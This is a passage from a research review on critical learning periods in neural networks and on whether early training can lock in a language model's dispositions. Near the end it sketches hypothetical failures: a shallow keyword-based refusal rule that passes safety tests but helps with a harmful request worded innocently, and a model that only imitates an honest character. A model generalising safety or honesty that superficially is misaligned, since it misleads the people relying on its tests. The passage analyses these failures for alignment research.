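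Corruptions that altered the image's fine texture did the most harm, while changes in colour or brightness did none. At moderate severity, Gaussian noise caused the largest loss after 140 epochs of deficit, but at a much higher severity it did less harm than pixelation or Gaussian blur. Pawlak expects that any corruption severe enough to hide the object entirely would have the same effect as the pure noise in the original experiment.

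So a network's critical period depends on the kind of disruption. The same network, trained the same way, can be badly harmed by early blur but not at all by early relabelling.

### What changes the size of the window

Achille and colleagues added layers while keeping the learning rate fixed, and found that early blur harmed deeper networks more. A ResNet-18 had a sharper critical period than the plain convolutional network. Its shortcuts help the error signal reach the lowest layers, so a weak error signal is unlikely to be the cause. Critical periods also appeared in a network without convolutional filters, trained on handwritten digits, and in networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update using running averages of recent gradients.

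The length and sharpness of the window also depended on weight decay, a penalty set by the experimenter that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. The window was shorter and sharper without weight decay, and became longer and less sharp as the penalty increased, until the penalty was so strong that the network no longer trained properly.

The learning rate needs a closer look. In the main experiment it started at 0.05 and fell by 3 per cent each epoch, so that after $t$ epochs it was

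$$\eta_t = 0.05 \times 0.97^{t}$$

A network trained on blurred images until epoch 60 began training on sharp images at 16 per cent of the initial learning rate, and one trained on blurred images until epoch 100 began at about 5 per cent. That difference alone could produce what looks like a critical period.

Achille and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained another set of networks at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The window became longer but didn't disappear, and they concluded that the falling rate could not explain the window. The control is sound as an answer to that objection, but 0.001 is a fiftieth of their main network's starting rate and a hundredth of their ResNet-18's. No network in the paper went back to a high learning rate after the blur ended.

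### Networks with two eyes

A kitten raised with one eye closed loses the use of that eye partly because the other eye takes over its brain cells. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, built a network in which the same competition could happen. They cut each CIFAR-10 picture into left and right halves, sent each half through its own early layers, and fed the sum of the two results to the later layers. They blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained the network on two sharp halves for 180 more epochs.

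To see which half each unit of the network relied on, they held the right half fixed, swapped in many different left halves and measured how much the unit's output varied. Then they did the reverse. From the two variances, $V_L$ and $V_R$, they calculated an index:

$$R = \frac{V_L - V_R}{V_L + V_R}$$

$R$ is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, $-1$ for one that responds only to the right half, and 0 for one that uses both equally. For example, $R$ would be 0.5 if swapping left halves made a unit vary three times as much as swapping right halves.

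In a normally trained network, most units scored near zero on the index, responding about equally to both halves of the picture. After a long enough early blur, nearly every unit responded only to the half that had stayed sharp, and 180 epochs of training with both halves sharp didn't change this. The network's accuracy fell much less than one would expect from the index, because one half of a picture is often enough to recognise a cat. There was a similar mismatch in the monkey that regained much of its sight while most of its cortical cells still did not respond to the deprived eye.

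Kleinman and colleagues then kept both halves sharp but took them from different pictures, and had the network name one of the two, chosen at random. They compare this to a squint, in which both eyes see well but not the same thing. After a long period of mismatched halves, almost every unit responded to only one side. Deeper networks were again impaired more by one-sided blur.

Accuracy fell most when the task required both sources. Kleinman and colleagues gave a transformer (the type of network also used in language models) two frames from the same video clip and trained it to name the action. Telling some actions apart requires seeing the movement between the frames. When the frames came from unrelated clips for 20 of the 120 epochs, final accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent, depending on when those 20 epochs occurred.

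But a different training objective largely prevented the damage. The transformer had to fill in missing patches of both frames rather than name the action. Three quarters of the patches were hidden, and it could use one frame to work out what was missing from the other. After 800 epochs of this, 200 of them with mismatched frames, it trained for 20 epochs on naming actions. Early mismatches did much less harm than when it had trained only on labels. Kleinman and colleagues think that reconstruction forces the two sources to cooperate, whereas training on labels lets them compete. The learning rates and run lengths also differed between the two set-ups, so the objective may explain only part of the difference. Still, filling in hidden patches is closer to language-model pretraining than naming actions is, so the results with labels may not carry over to language models.

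### Regularization that works only early

Regularization is any addition to training that discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training pictures. Weight decay is one kind. Another is data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the pictures so that the network rarely sees exactly the same one twice. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) treated missing regularization as a deficit and asked when it did harm.

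In one study, researchers trained networks for 200 epochs and either switched regularization off partway through or switched it on late. Switching it off after about 100 epochs did not hurt performance. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late raised the test error from 5 to 7 per cent, and starting it even later gave no benefit. The researchers also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, starting at different points in training. Compared with no weight decay, this improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at the start of training, 1.39 points when it began at epoch 25, and 0.24 points when it began at epoch 50.

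By contrast, fifty epochs of data augmentation helped about equally whenever they were applied during training. This again suggests studying critical periods separately for each intervention.

Golatkar and colleagues argue that late weight decay fails because the early phase has already steered the network into a region where no nearby solution generalises well. They show that the weights keep moving after the regularization changes, so the network isn't simply stuck. There is a less interesting explanation for part of the effect, though. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each update is

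$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla L(w_t) + \lambda w_t\right)$$

so the learning rate multiplies the pull towards zero as well. On their main schedule, the rate at epoch 50 is about 22 per cent of what it was at the start. A network that starts weight decay then gets a weaker treatment as well as a later one. They found similar results on a schedule that cuts the rate tenfold every 60 epochs, but there too the rate drops soon after epoch 50.

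They tried a constant learning rate, which would separate timing from strength. At 0.001, the test error was almost twice as high as on the other schedules, and they called the result inconclusive. Achille and colleagues had used the same rate for their control and judged that it let their network converge, so the two papers don't flatly contradict each other, but these networks evidently don't learn well at that rate.

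More recent work tends to assume the early window exists and use it to save computing time. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) look for the epoch after which a network no longer needs data augmentation, the computationally heavy step of making extra copies of the training pictures. They track how far the weights have turned from their random starting direction, measured by cosine distance, and fit a straight line to the last five epochs. When the slope falls to 45 degrees on a normalised plot, they stop the augmentation. This cut training time by up to 60 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

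They define the end of a critical period as the epoch after which such training recipes "provide little or no benefit". This definition is useful for saving electricity, but it is weaker than the one used in biology, because extra augmentation may stop helping simply when the network has had enough of it. Testing whether a network that missed augmentation early could catch up would require withholding it early and supplying it late, as Golatkar and colleagues did.

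### Raising the learning rate again

Pawlak tested a learning-rate reset, which the constant-rate control had left out. When the blur ended, the learning rate returned to its starting value of 0.1 and decayed as if training had just begun. The network recovered most of its lost accuracy, though a small gap remained.

Pawlak also tried restarting at other learning rates, and recovery improved as the restart rate rose. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur left networks worse off than keeping them on the original schedule. That schedule is still at about 0.054 after 20 epochs and about 0.030 after 40, so the restart cut the learning rate at least thirtyfold.

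Differences in learning rate largely reconcile the claim of irreversible damage with the evidence of recovery. Achille and colleagues found that a network trained with a falling learning rate, or a constant rate of 0.001, doesn't recover from long exposure to blurred images in 160 epochs. Pawlak found that a similar network mostly does recover in 160 epochs if the rate goes back up to 0.1. Over 160 epochs, a constant rate of 0.001 adds up to only about a tenth of the total step size that the original schedule gave an undamaged network. The extra checks by Kleinman and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they used other starting rates and a constant rate of 0.0005, and did not raise the rate after the deficit.

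A learning-rate restart may be less effective when the deficit affects only some of the classes. Pawlak blurred the pictures of one, two or five of the ten classes during the early phase and left the others sharp. The networks often mistook pictures from the sharp classes for members of the blurred classes, and when half the classes had been blurred, they confused the two halves in both directions. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these errors, so the damage is easy to miss. Pawlak concludes that such deficits respond less to a restart, but the evidence is thin. The paper shows which classes the networks confused but has no recovery curve like the one for blur of all ten classes.

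If the finding holds up, it is relevant to values, because a flaw in a model's dispositions is more likely to affect only some topics than everything it writes.

### Starting from a trained network

A network can lose accuracy from early training even when the early pictures have nothing wrong with them. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of the available pictures until it had learned them, then continued on the full set. They compared it with a network that started from random weights and trained on the full set throughout. The two fitted their training pictures equally well, but the one with the head start usually did worse on new pictures. For a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.001, the percentages correct were:

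| Pictures and optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |

The gaps were larger on harder tasks, and even a few epochs on the half set caused damage. Logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, hardly suffered from a warm start. Ash and Adams regard critical periods as a special case of the same problem, since the early images in their experiments were sharp and came from the same distribution as the later ones.

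They then tried to close the gap by varying the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and the batch size from 16 to 128 in both rounds of training. Some warm-started networks did catch up with fresh ones, but they did so by forgetting most of what they had learned in the first round. They took about as long to train as the fresh networks, and their final weights bore little resemblance to their weights at the start of the second round.

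Pawlak links the two lines of research by treating warm-starting as a kind of deficit. A network that spent its early epochs on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 2 per cent of the training set, ended up further behind than one that had trained on blurred versions of the full set. Restarting the learning rate at 0.1 closed this gap completely. Pawlak doesn't report how much the recovered networks had forgotten. The result from Ash and Adams makes it plausible that restarts work by erasing the early training, at least in part, in which case recovery takes roughly as much training as a new run.

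Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before the new data arrives, they multiply every weight by a number below one and add a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the network recovered without discarding everything it had learned. It reached the same accuracy as one trained from scratch each time, and trained much faster. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the pictures it was already trained on, so old and new pictures produce errors of similar size. Without shrinking, the new pictures dominate the updates.

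*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that modern warm-started networks can generally still fit new data but are less accurate on unseen examples than freshly trained networks. Combining shrink and perturb with weight decay and data augmentation narrowed the gap.

### Resets and long training

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, gives a more extreme example of early damage that later training didn't repair. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further data points, the agent still hadn't recovered.

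The agent's experience did not cause its poor performance. Agents of this type store what they have seen in a memory called a replay buffer. In a separate experiment, Nikishin and colleagues overtrained an agent less drastically, with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance.

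Their remedy is to reset part or all of the network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer raised a standard agent's average score from 0.380 to 0.478, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. On simulated robots, resetting an agent's whole network raised the same kind of average from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, because the agent could relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

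A developer could in principle do the same for a language model by reinitialising its last layers and retraining on stored text. The compute required would depend on how much of the original training those layers had to repeat to become useful again.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied networks that train for far longer, on one task after another. In one test, networks learned thousands of small problems in sequence, each requiring them to tell two classes of photograph apart, such as cats from houses. Well-tuned networks scored up to 88 per cent on early problems. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse. In other networks that had lost plasticity, many units had stopped responding to nearly all inputs.

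In another test, they taught an 18-layer network to recognise CIFAR-100 classes five at a time, training it for 200 epochs on each new set together with the old ones. They reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of each set. The network did better than one retrained from scratch for the first 40 classes, but then fell behind, and its accuracy was 5 per cent lower with all 100 classes. So repeatedly resetting the learning rate, even to the high value that nearly repaired the damage from blur, doesn't preserve plasticity indefinitely.

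The gap disappeared with what Dohare and colleagues call continual backpropagation. This method gives new random weights to the least-used units, about one every 200 updates in the last layer. Shrink and perturb reduced the gap but did not close it.

This loss of plasticity isn't quite a critical period, because the network wasn't deprived of anything in its first epochs and learned its first few dozen classes well. Its ability to learn declined as training continued. But the practical effect could be similar for whatever data arrives last, so a developer would want to know whether a language model has lost plasticity by the time post-training begins.

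### What "irreversible" means here

Achille and colleagues write that networks cannot overcome early deficits, "no matter how much additional training is performed", but they tested only 160 epochs of sharp pictures, at learning rates that were either falling or very low. Pawlak varied the strength of the later training by changing the learning rate. Accuracy kept improving as the rate went up, with only a small gap left at the highest value. In this report's terms, these networks have a sensitive period for fine visual detail, and perhaps a small critical component that still stronger training might or might not remove. One short preprint is limited evidence, but it tests the claim more directly than the original control did.

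The heavily primed agent is a harder case, since almost a million further data points did not repair the damage. Fresh weights helped other agents, including the one that Nikishin and colleagues overtrained less drastically, but that doesn't show that a reset would have rescued this one. The successful treatments, which include a high learning rate, shrinking the weights and adding noise, resetting layers, and reinitialising idle units, all disturb what the network has already learned so that it can learn something new, though they differ in how much they discard. Likewise, an enzyme that dissolved the nets around adult rats' inhibitory cells restored plasticity when ordinary experience would not have.

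Whether damage is irreversible therefore depends on both the kind of damage and the kind of later training. For a language model, the relevant later training is midtraining and post-training. In the Olmo recipe, the learning rate restarts fairly close to its pretraining peak for midtraining but stays far below that peak in post-training. If only learning rate mattered, midtraining would look more like the restart, in which blurred networks mostly recovered, and post-training more like the constant-rate control, in which they failed to recover.

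## Mathematical accounts of why early learning can lock in

The deprivation experiments show that the order of training data can matter, but not why. An ideal Bayesian reasoner reaches the same conclusion in whatever order the evidence arrives, so something in gradient descent must make the order matter. Whether honesty could have a critical period depends partly on what that something is.

### Fisher information and the strength of connections

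Achille and colleagues offered the first explanation. The wiring of an artificial network never changes during training, but some of its connections matter far more than others, so they looked for a way to measure how much. Suppose an experimenter nudges the weights $w$ by a small amount $\delta w$ and sees how far the network's predicted probabilities move. On average over the training pictures, the shift is proportional to

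$$\delta w^{\top} F\, \delta w, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\;\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)^{\top}\right]$$

where $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $y$ for picture $x$. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the weights. It has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute, so Achille and colleagues used its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal:

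$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\rVert^2\right]$$

To estimate the trace, the experimenter shows the network a picture, samples a label from the network's predictions, and computes the squared length of the gradient of that label's log-probability. The estimate is the average of this value over many pictures. Because the label comes from the network, not the dataset, the trace measures how sensitive the output is to the weights rather than how wrong the output is.

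The trace climbs steeply at first as a network learns, then falls once test accuracy starts to level off, even though accuracy is still rising slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the fall as the network shedding redundant connections, and compare it to development in the macaque visual cortex, where synapses multiply early and the brain then prunes them.

A short period of blur does the most damage in epochs when the trace is high, and little once the trace has fallen. The match is striking because the trace was measured in a network trained without blurred images, while the damage was measured from the final test scores of networks trained with them. But Achille and colleagues matched the two curves by fitting an exponential function with three free constants. Their evidence therefore shows that the curves rise and fall together, but not that the trace predicts the size of the damage.

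Part of the fall could also simply reflect the network's growing confidence about its training pictures, because Fisher information shrinks as confidence grows. For example, a classifier with a single weight $w$ and two labels gives the first label the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. Its Fisher information for picture $x$ is $x^2 p(1-p)$, which is $0.25x^2$ when the classifier is undecided and only about $0.01x^2$ when it is 99 per cent sure. A confident network does learn little from pictures it already gets right, but it may still learn a lot from new ones that it gets wrong.

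The measurements for separate layers are more informative. In a normally trained convolutional network, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers, which process medium-sized details. After 100 epochs of blur, most of it was in the top layers, because blur destroys fine and medium detail and leaves only the overall layout of a picture. If the blur ended early enough, much of the top layers' share moved to the middle layers, but if it ended late, the shares hardly changed. Achille and colleagues call this ability to redistribute information "information plasticity". Upside-down pictures, which do no lasting harm, left the shares as they were. Pure noise strengthened the lower layers instead, and Achille and colleagues suggest this may be why networks recover from it more easily.

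### The bottleneck and the valley

Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, and training as a walk downhill. High curvature corresponds to a narrow, steep-sided gully and low curvature to a broad valley. On this picture, the trace rises early in training as the network passes through a gully while learning its features, then falls as it reaches a valley. A change in the data can send the network along another route before it passes through the gully, but once through, it cannot leave the valley it has reached.

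Achille and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They prefer it to the simpler idea that early blur moves the network close to a bad resting point, because a network would then either get stuck there or escape completely, whereas the actual damage grows smoothly with the length of the blur. A single bottleneck doesn't obviously explain smooth damage any better, but a series of them, one for each feature, would, and they do write of a network crossing "all bottlenecks". They also found that the networks most affected by blur ended in sharper, more curved regions of the loss surface, but warn that this sharpness may be a by-product, because training has largely settled the final accuracy well before the end.

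Whether a network stays stuck also depends on the learning rate. Networks trained on blurred images mostly recovered when Pawlak raised the learning rate again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trapped in an inescapable valley of the loss landscape.

### Two pathways learning one feature

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) give a more exact explanation in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, using networks simple enough to solve mathematically. The layers of these networks only multiply and add, without the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network. They have no units that can fall silent, and the researchers kept the learning rate constant, so neither silent units nor a changing learning rate can cause their critical periods. The networks can represent only linear functions, but the way they learn is still complicated because their weights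 multiply one another.

Their network has two pathways, $a$ and $b$, like two eyes. The input goes through both, and the output is the sum of the results. The task splits into separate features, and under suitable starting conditions the network learns each one independently of the others, so it is enough to follow a single feature. Let $S$ be the strength with which the output should respond to it. In a pathway with $D$ layers the feature passes through $D$ weights in a row, and the pathway's strength $u$ is their product. The loss for this feature is

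$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S - u_a - u_b\right)^2$$

Write $e = S - u_a - u_b$ for the remaining error. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate equal to $e$ times the product of the other weights in its pathway. Now suppose the pathway is balanced, meaning that its $D$ weights all have the same value $v$, so that $u = v^D$. Each weight then changes at the rate $e\,v^{D-1}$. A change in any one weight changes $u$ by $v^{D-1}$ times as much, and there are $D$ of them, so

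$$\frac{du}{dt} = D \cdot v^{D-1} \cdot e\,v^{D-1} = D\,v^{2D-2}\,e$$

Since $v = u^{1/D}$, this gives for pathway $a$

$$\frac{du_a}{dt} = D\,u_a^{\,2-2/D}\,(S - u_a - u_b)$$

and the same for $b$ with $u_b$ in front. The two pathways share one error term. Once their combined strength reaches $S$, both stop learning, however unequally they have divided the feature between them.

Kleinman and colleagues imitate a closed eye by not updating the weights of pathway $b$ for a while. The output of $b$ is still added to the total, so pathway $a$ learns whatever $b$ leaves unexplained.

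Suppose that $S = 10$, that both pathways start at 0.01, and that the experimenter blocks $b$ until $a$ has reached 5. From then on both are free to learn. Dividing one equation by the other removes the time and the error:

$$\frac{du_a}{u_a^{\,2-2/D}} = \frac{du_b}{u_b^{\,2-2/D}}$$

With two layers the exponent is 1, and integrating gives a ratio $u_a/u_b$ that stays constant after the block. The ratio is 500 when the block ends, so $b$ finishes at $10/501$, or about 0.020. With four layers the exponent is 1.5, and the difference $1/\sqrt{u_b} - 1/\sqrt{u_a}$ stays constant instead. It is $10 - 0.447 = 9.553$ when the block ends. Since $u_a$ finishes at nearly 10, $1/\sqrt{u_b}$ finishes at about $9.553 + 0.316 = 9.869$, and $u_b$ at about 0.0103. Without a block, $b$ would have reached 5 at any depth.

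| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of $b$ after the early block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.505 |
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.010 |

With one layer, a pathway's growth doesn't depend on its own strength, so $a$ and $b$ each gain half of the remaining 4.99. With two layers, both grow by the same percentage. Pathway $a$ only has to double to close the gap, so $b$ also doubles but stays close to zero. With four layers, a pathway's percentage growth rate rises with the square root of its strength. When the block ends, $a$'s percentage growth rate is about 22 times $b$'s, and by the time $a$ has doubled, $b$ has grown by less than 3 per cent.

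Now suppose the experimenter blocks $b$ only after both pathways have reached 5. The block has no effect, however long it lasts, because the error is already zero. The critical period in this model closes without any loss of plasticity. Pathway $b$ follows the same learning rule throughout, but there is no longer any error to drive learning.

Depth also magnifies accidental differences. With no block, if $b$ starts at 0.010 and $a$ at 0.012, they end at about 4.5 and 5.5 in a two-layer network, and at about 0.7 and 9.3 in a four-layer one.

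### One window for each feature

Kleinman and colleagues checked the equations against full networks with four layers in each pathway, using a task with eight features. When they blocked $b$ for the first 150 epochs, $a$ learned every feature. The same block at epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which neither pathway had learned yet, and at epoch 750 it had no effect. The results were similar in networks with standard nonlinear units, although in one type the block at epoch 400 also slightly affected partly learned features.

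*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already shown that deep linear networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. A stronger feature leaves its plateau sooner, so the network learns it first. In this model, each feature therefore has its own window, which closes when the network has learned that feature. A longer block would affect more features, so the damage should grow smoothly with the block's length.

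They also imitated Guillery's experiment on a kitten with one eye closed and a patch of retina destroyed in the other. They blocked pathway $b$ for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from pathway $a$. After the block, $b$ learned only that feature, so it could still learn, but only what $a$ had not already learned.

The two-pathway network learns the correct function in all of these experiments, but which pathway it uses to compute that function is fixed early in training. For an AI developer, this might be harmless, or it might matter a great deal if one mechanism fails in unfamiliar situations and the other doesn't.

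The derivation also assumes very small steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that large steps override the winner-takes-all result and spread features across the pathways again, because lopsided solutions are sharper. The worked example suggests how. Near a minimum, gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the steepest curvature there. In the example, the sharpness at zero error is $D\,(u_a^{2-2/D} + u_b^{2-2/D})$. With four layers, this is about 126 when $a$ holds the whole feature and about 89 when the two pathways share it equally. A learning rate of 0.02 is stable only if the sharpness is below 100, so only the equal solution is stable. With two layers, both solutions have a sharpness of 20, so they become unstable at the same learning rate.

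This may be one reason restarting the learning rate helped the blurred networks, though nobody has shown that the two effects are the same.

### When one task spoils the next

The two-pathway network always learns its task, so it can't explain why a network trained on blurred pictures makes more mistakes afterwards. To account for this, Kleinman and colleagues used a second problem, matrix completion. The network is given some entries of a table and must fill in the rest, much as a film service guesses how its customers would rate films they haven't watched. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure, meaning a low rank. The rank is the number of independent patterns in the table, so if every customer's ratings are a mixture of the same five tastes, the table has rank 5.

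The network represents the table as a product of $D$ matrices and trains only on the visible entries. A deep network of this kind that starts from small random weights tends to settle on a low-rank table, which is usually correct. Kleinman and colleagues used 100-by-100 tables, usually with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible. They trained networks on one table for varying lengths of time, then on a different table for another 30,000 epochs.

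Long pretraining on a table of rank 10 made a three-layer network worse at filling in a table of rank 5. Pretraining on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm, and the harm from the rank-10 table disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were visible. A one-layer network was not harmed, but only because it never learns anything about the hidden entries. When trained from scratch, it had an average squared error of 0.795, compared with 0.0001 for the three-layer network.

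With 2,000 entries of the second table visible, a network that switches to it early has formed few patterns and still finds a low-rank solution. A network that switches late keeps the surplus patterns from the first table and adjusts them to fit the visible entries of the second, so it gets the hidden entries wrong. With 4,000 entries visible, the surplus patterns vanish and exactly five patterns remain, regardless of when the network switches. A rough count helps explain the difference. Specifying a 100-by-100 table takes 1,900 independent numbers at rank 10 and 975 at rank 5, so 2,000 visible entries hardly constrain the surplus patterns, while 4,000 rule most of them out.

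In another version, the table stayed the same, but the network saw only 1,000 of its entries at first and 1,500 later. Deeper networks again did worse after a long first stage. This resembles what Ash and Adams found with warm-started networks, which also fitted their training data but did worse on new data.

Early training does damage here when what the network has already learned fits the later data well enough but is wrong on other data. More late data of the right kind repairs the damage. With three layers and a few thousand entries, the network therefore has a sensitive period, and its length depends on how much the later data can rule out.

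### Where training ends up

A different line of research starts from the final weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies and finished training both, with the pictures in a different random order and with different random crops. They then walked in a straight line from one set of final weights, $W_1$, to the other, $W_2$, measuring the error $\mathcal{E}$ along the way. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average at its ends:

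$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big)$$

The two copies count as linearly connected if the barrier is below 2 percentage points, meaning both ended in the same low region of the landscape.

Copies that split at the very start almost always ended in different regions, and halfway along the line the network did no better than guessing. The exception was a very small network that reads handwritten digits. Copies that split a little later ended in the same region:

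| Network | Pictures | Share of training before the region is settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later in training also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues trained some copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from those without the extra training.

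Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that the region of the loss landscape where a ResNet-20 ends up is likewise settled early, within two or three epochs out of 200. They also tracked the network's tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one picture changes its answers to others. The kernel changed fast until the region was settled, then slowly and steadily for the rest of training. They froze the kernel at various points and continued with a simplified form of training that leaves it fixed. The network had to train for 30 to 90 epochs before freezing for the frozen version to do as well as the full network. The region is therefore settled long before the network has finished learning useful features. Even two copies in the same region disagree about some test pictures, though less than copies in different regions do.

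The timing of these results doesn't fit a critical period, although they look like one and people sometimes cite them as one. Networks settle on a region within a few epochs, whereas blur does the most harm around epoch 30, and final accuracy drops clearly only after 40 or more epochs of blur. The networks and schedules differ between the studies, but a tenfold gap is large. A network can apparently settle on a region while its images are still blurred and do fine afterwards.

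Frankle and colleagues also varied only the order and cropping of the images, so both copies learned from the same set. Testing whether early data decides the region a network ends up in would require giving the two copies different kinds of data after the split, then checking whether the copy that had missed something could still learn it.

### How firmly the region holds

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the random ordering and instead made one controlled change to the weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send a network to a different region. Half a per cent of the way through, changes of the same size had much less effect. After the halfway point, only a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights made a difference. But a large enough change always sent the network to a different region, even late in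 training.

Language models behaved differently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older kind of language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and disturbed the fine-tuning in the same way. On two of the five tasks, including one on whether a sentence answers a question, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint was the least stable. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics. They suspect that long pretraining makes a model brittle. Instability isn't the same as being easy to teach, but these results don't support the idea that a language model becomes harder to change the longer it is pretrained.

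The regions themselves may be less separate than they look. Researchers had found curved paths of low loss between networks that started from different random weights, which raises the question of why training doesn't wander along them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, answer that the floor of such a path is level but its sides get steeper away from the ends. Training is noisy, because each step uses only a small batch of data, and on average the noise pushes the weights towards the gentler sides. If $g$ is the steepness of the sides at a point along the path, the push is proportional to

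$$-T\,\frac{d \ln g}{dy}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B}$$

where $y$ is the position along the path, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B$ the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues placed image classifiers partway along a path and held them to it. The classifiers slid back towards the nearer end, in some cases even uphill. They slid faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Leaving the region is "statistically extremely unlikely", in their words, rather than forbidden.

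A high learning rate can therefore keep a network in its region, even though it helped the networks trained on blurred images recover. These results are compatible because the loss behaves differently in the two cases. Along Di Carlo's paths, the loss is about equally low everywhere, so only the noise determines where the network goes. After a deficit ends, the new data raise the loss at the network's current position, so training pushes it to move.

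Two different regions may contain the same solution, because the neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that matching up the neurons can connect networks with separate training histories. Kwok and colleagues tried such matching on their diverging copies, and it didn't lower the barriers between them. They take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might have changed the result.

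Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that networks with no straight low-loss line between them rely on different mechanisms. They also show that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on a misleading cue. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them may keep doing so if the fine-tuning pictures also show cows on grass.

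### What would have to suffice for a disposition

In both linear models, training changes the weights only in proportion to the remaining error, so an early solution locks in when it already fits the later data, even if it fits them in the wrong way. Applying this to a disposition means identifying what a language model might learn early that would leave little error for value training to correct.

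One possibility is that early learning locks in a shallow rule. Suppose a model learned early to refuse any request containing words like "bomb" or "poison", and nearly all the harmful requests in its later safety data contain such words. The rule gives the right answer almost every time, so little error remains to drive further learning, and the model never learns to recognise harm itself. It passes its safety tests but then helps someone who describes a poison without naming it.

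A text predictor learns to imitate both honest people and liars because it is trained on text from both. Post-training then adds conversations in which the assistant always tells the truth. The model can also fit these by imitating an honest character, with little change to anything else. Whether that amounts to an honest disposition depends on how reliably the model stays in character, which the training conversations may not reveal.

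Under either candidate, post-training can still change behaviour. Developers choose post-training examples largely because the base model handles them badly, so the initial error is large. The mechanism behind the behaviour may be hard to change. In matrix completion, the remedy was to add data late in training that the old solution couldn't fit. For the refusal rule, such data would be harmful requests phrased in innocent words and innocent questions about poison.

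The theory also poses a problem for instilling values early. If a developer trains a model for honesty first and then continues on ordinary web text, a model that predicts only honest statements will fail to predict the lies in that text. The error rises again, and the model learns to predict liars too. Early honesty would be safe from this only if the developer tied it to something the later text says little about, such as how one particular AI assistant speaks.

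Language models aren't linear, and their loss never reaches zero, because no model can predict the next word perfectly. So the mathematical models can help researchers choose what to test, but can't be used to predict how large any effect would be. The most direct test would be to teach a language model a shortcut such as the refusal rule early in training, then vary both the number of late examples and how many of them the shortcut gets wrong.

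## Language models and the order in which they learn languages and skills

Researchers have come closest to this kind of test with languages and skills, which are easier to measure than values. They can train one model on English from the start and another on German first, then English, and compare their English at the end. If language models had a critical period for language, the model that started English later would do worse no matter how much English it was trained on.

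### English from the start, or after German

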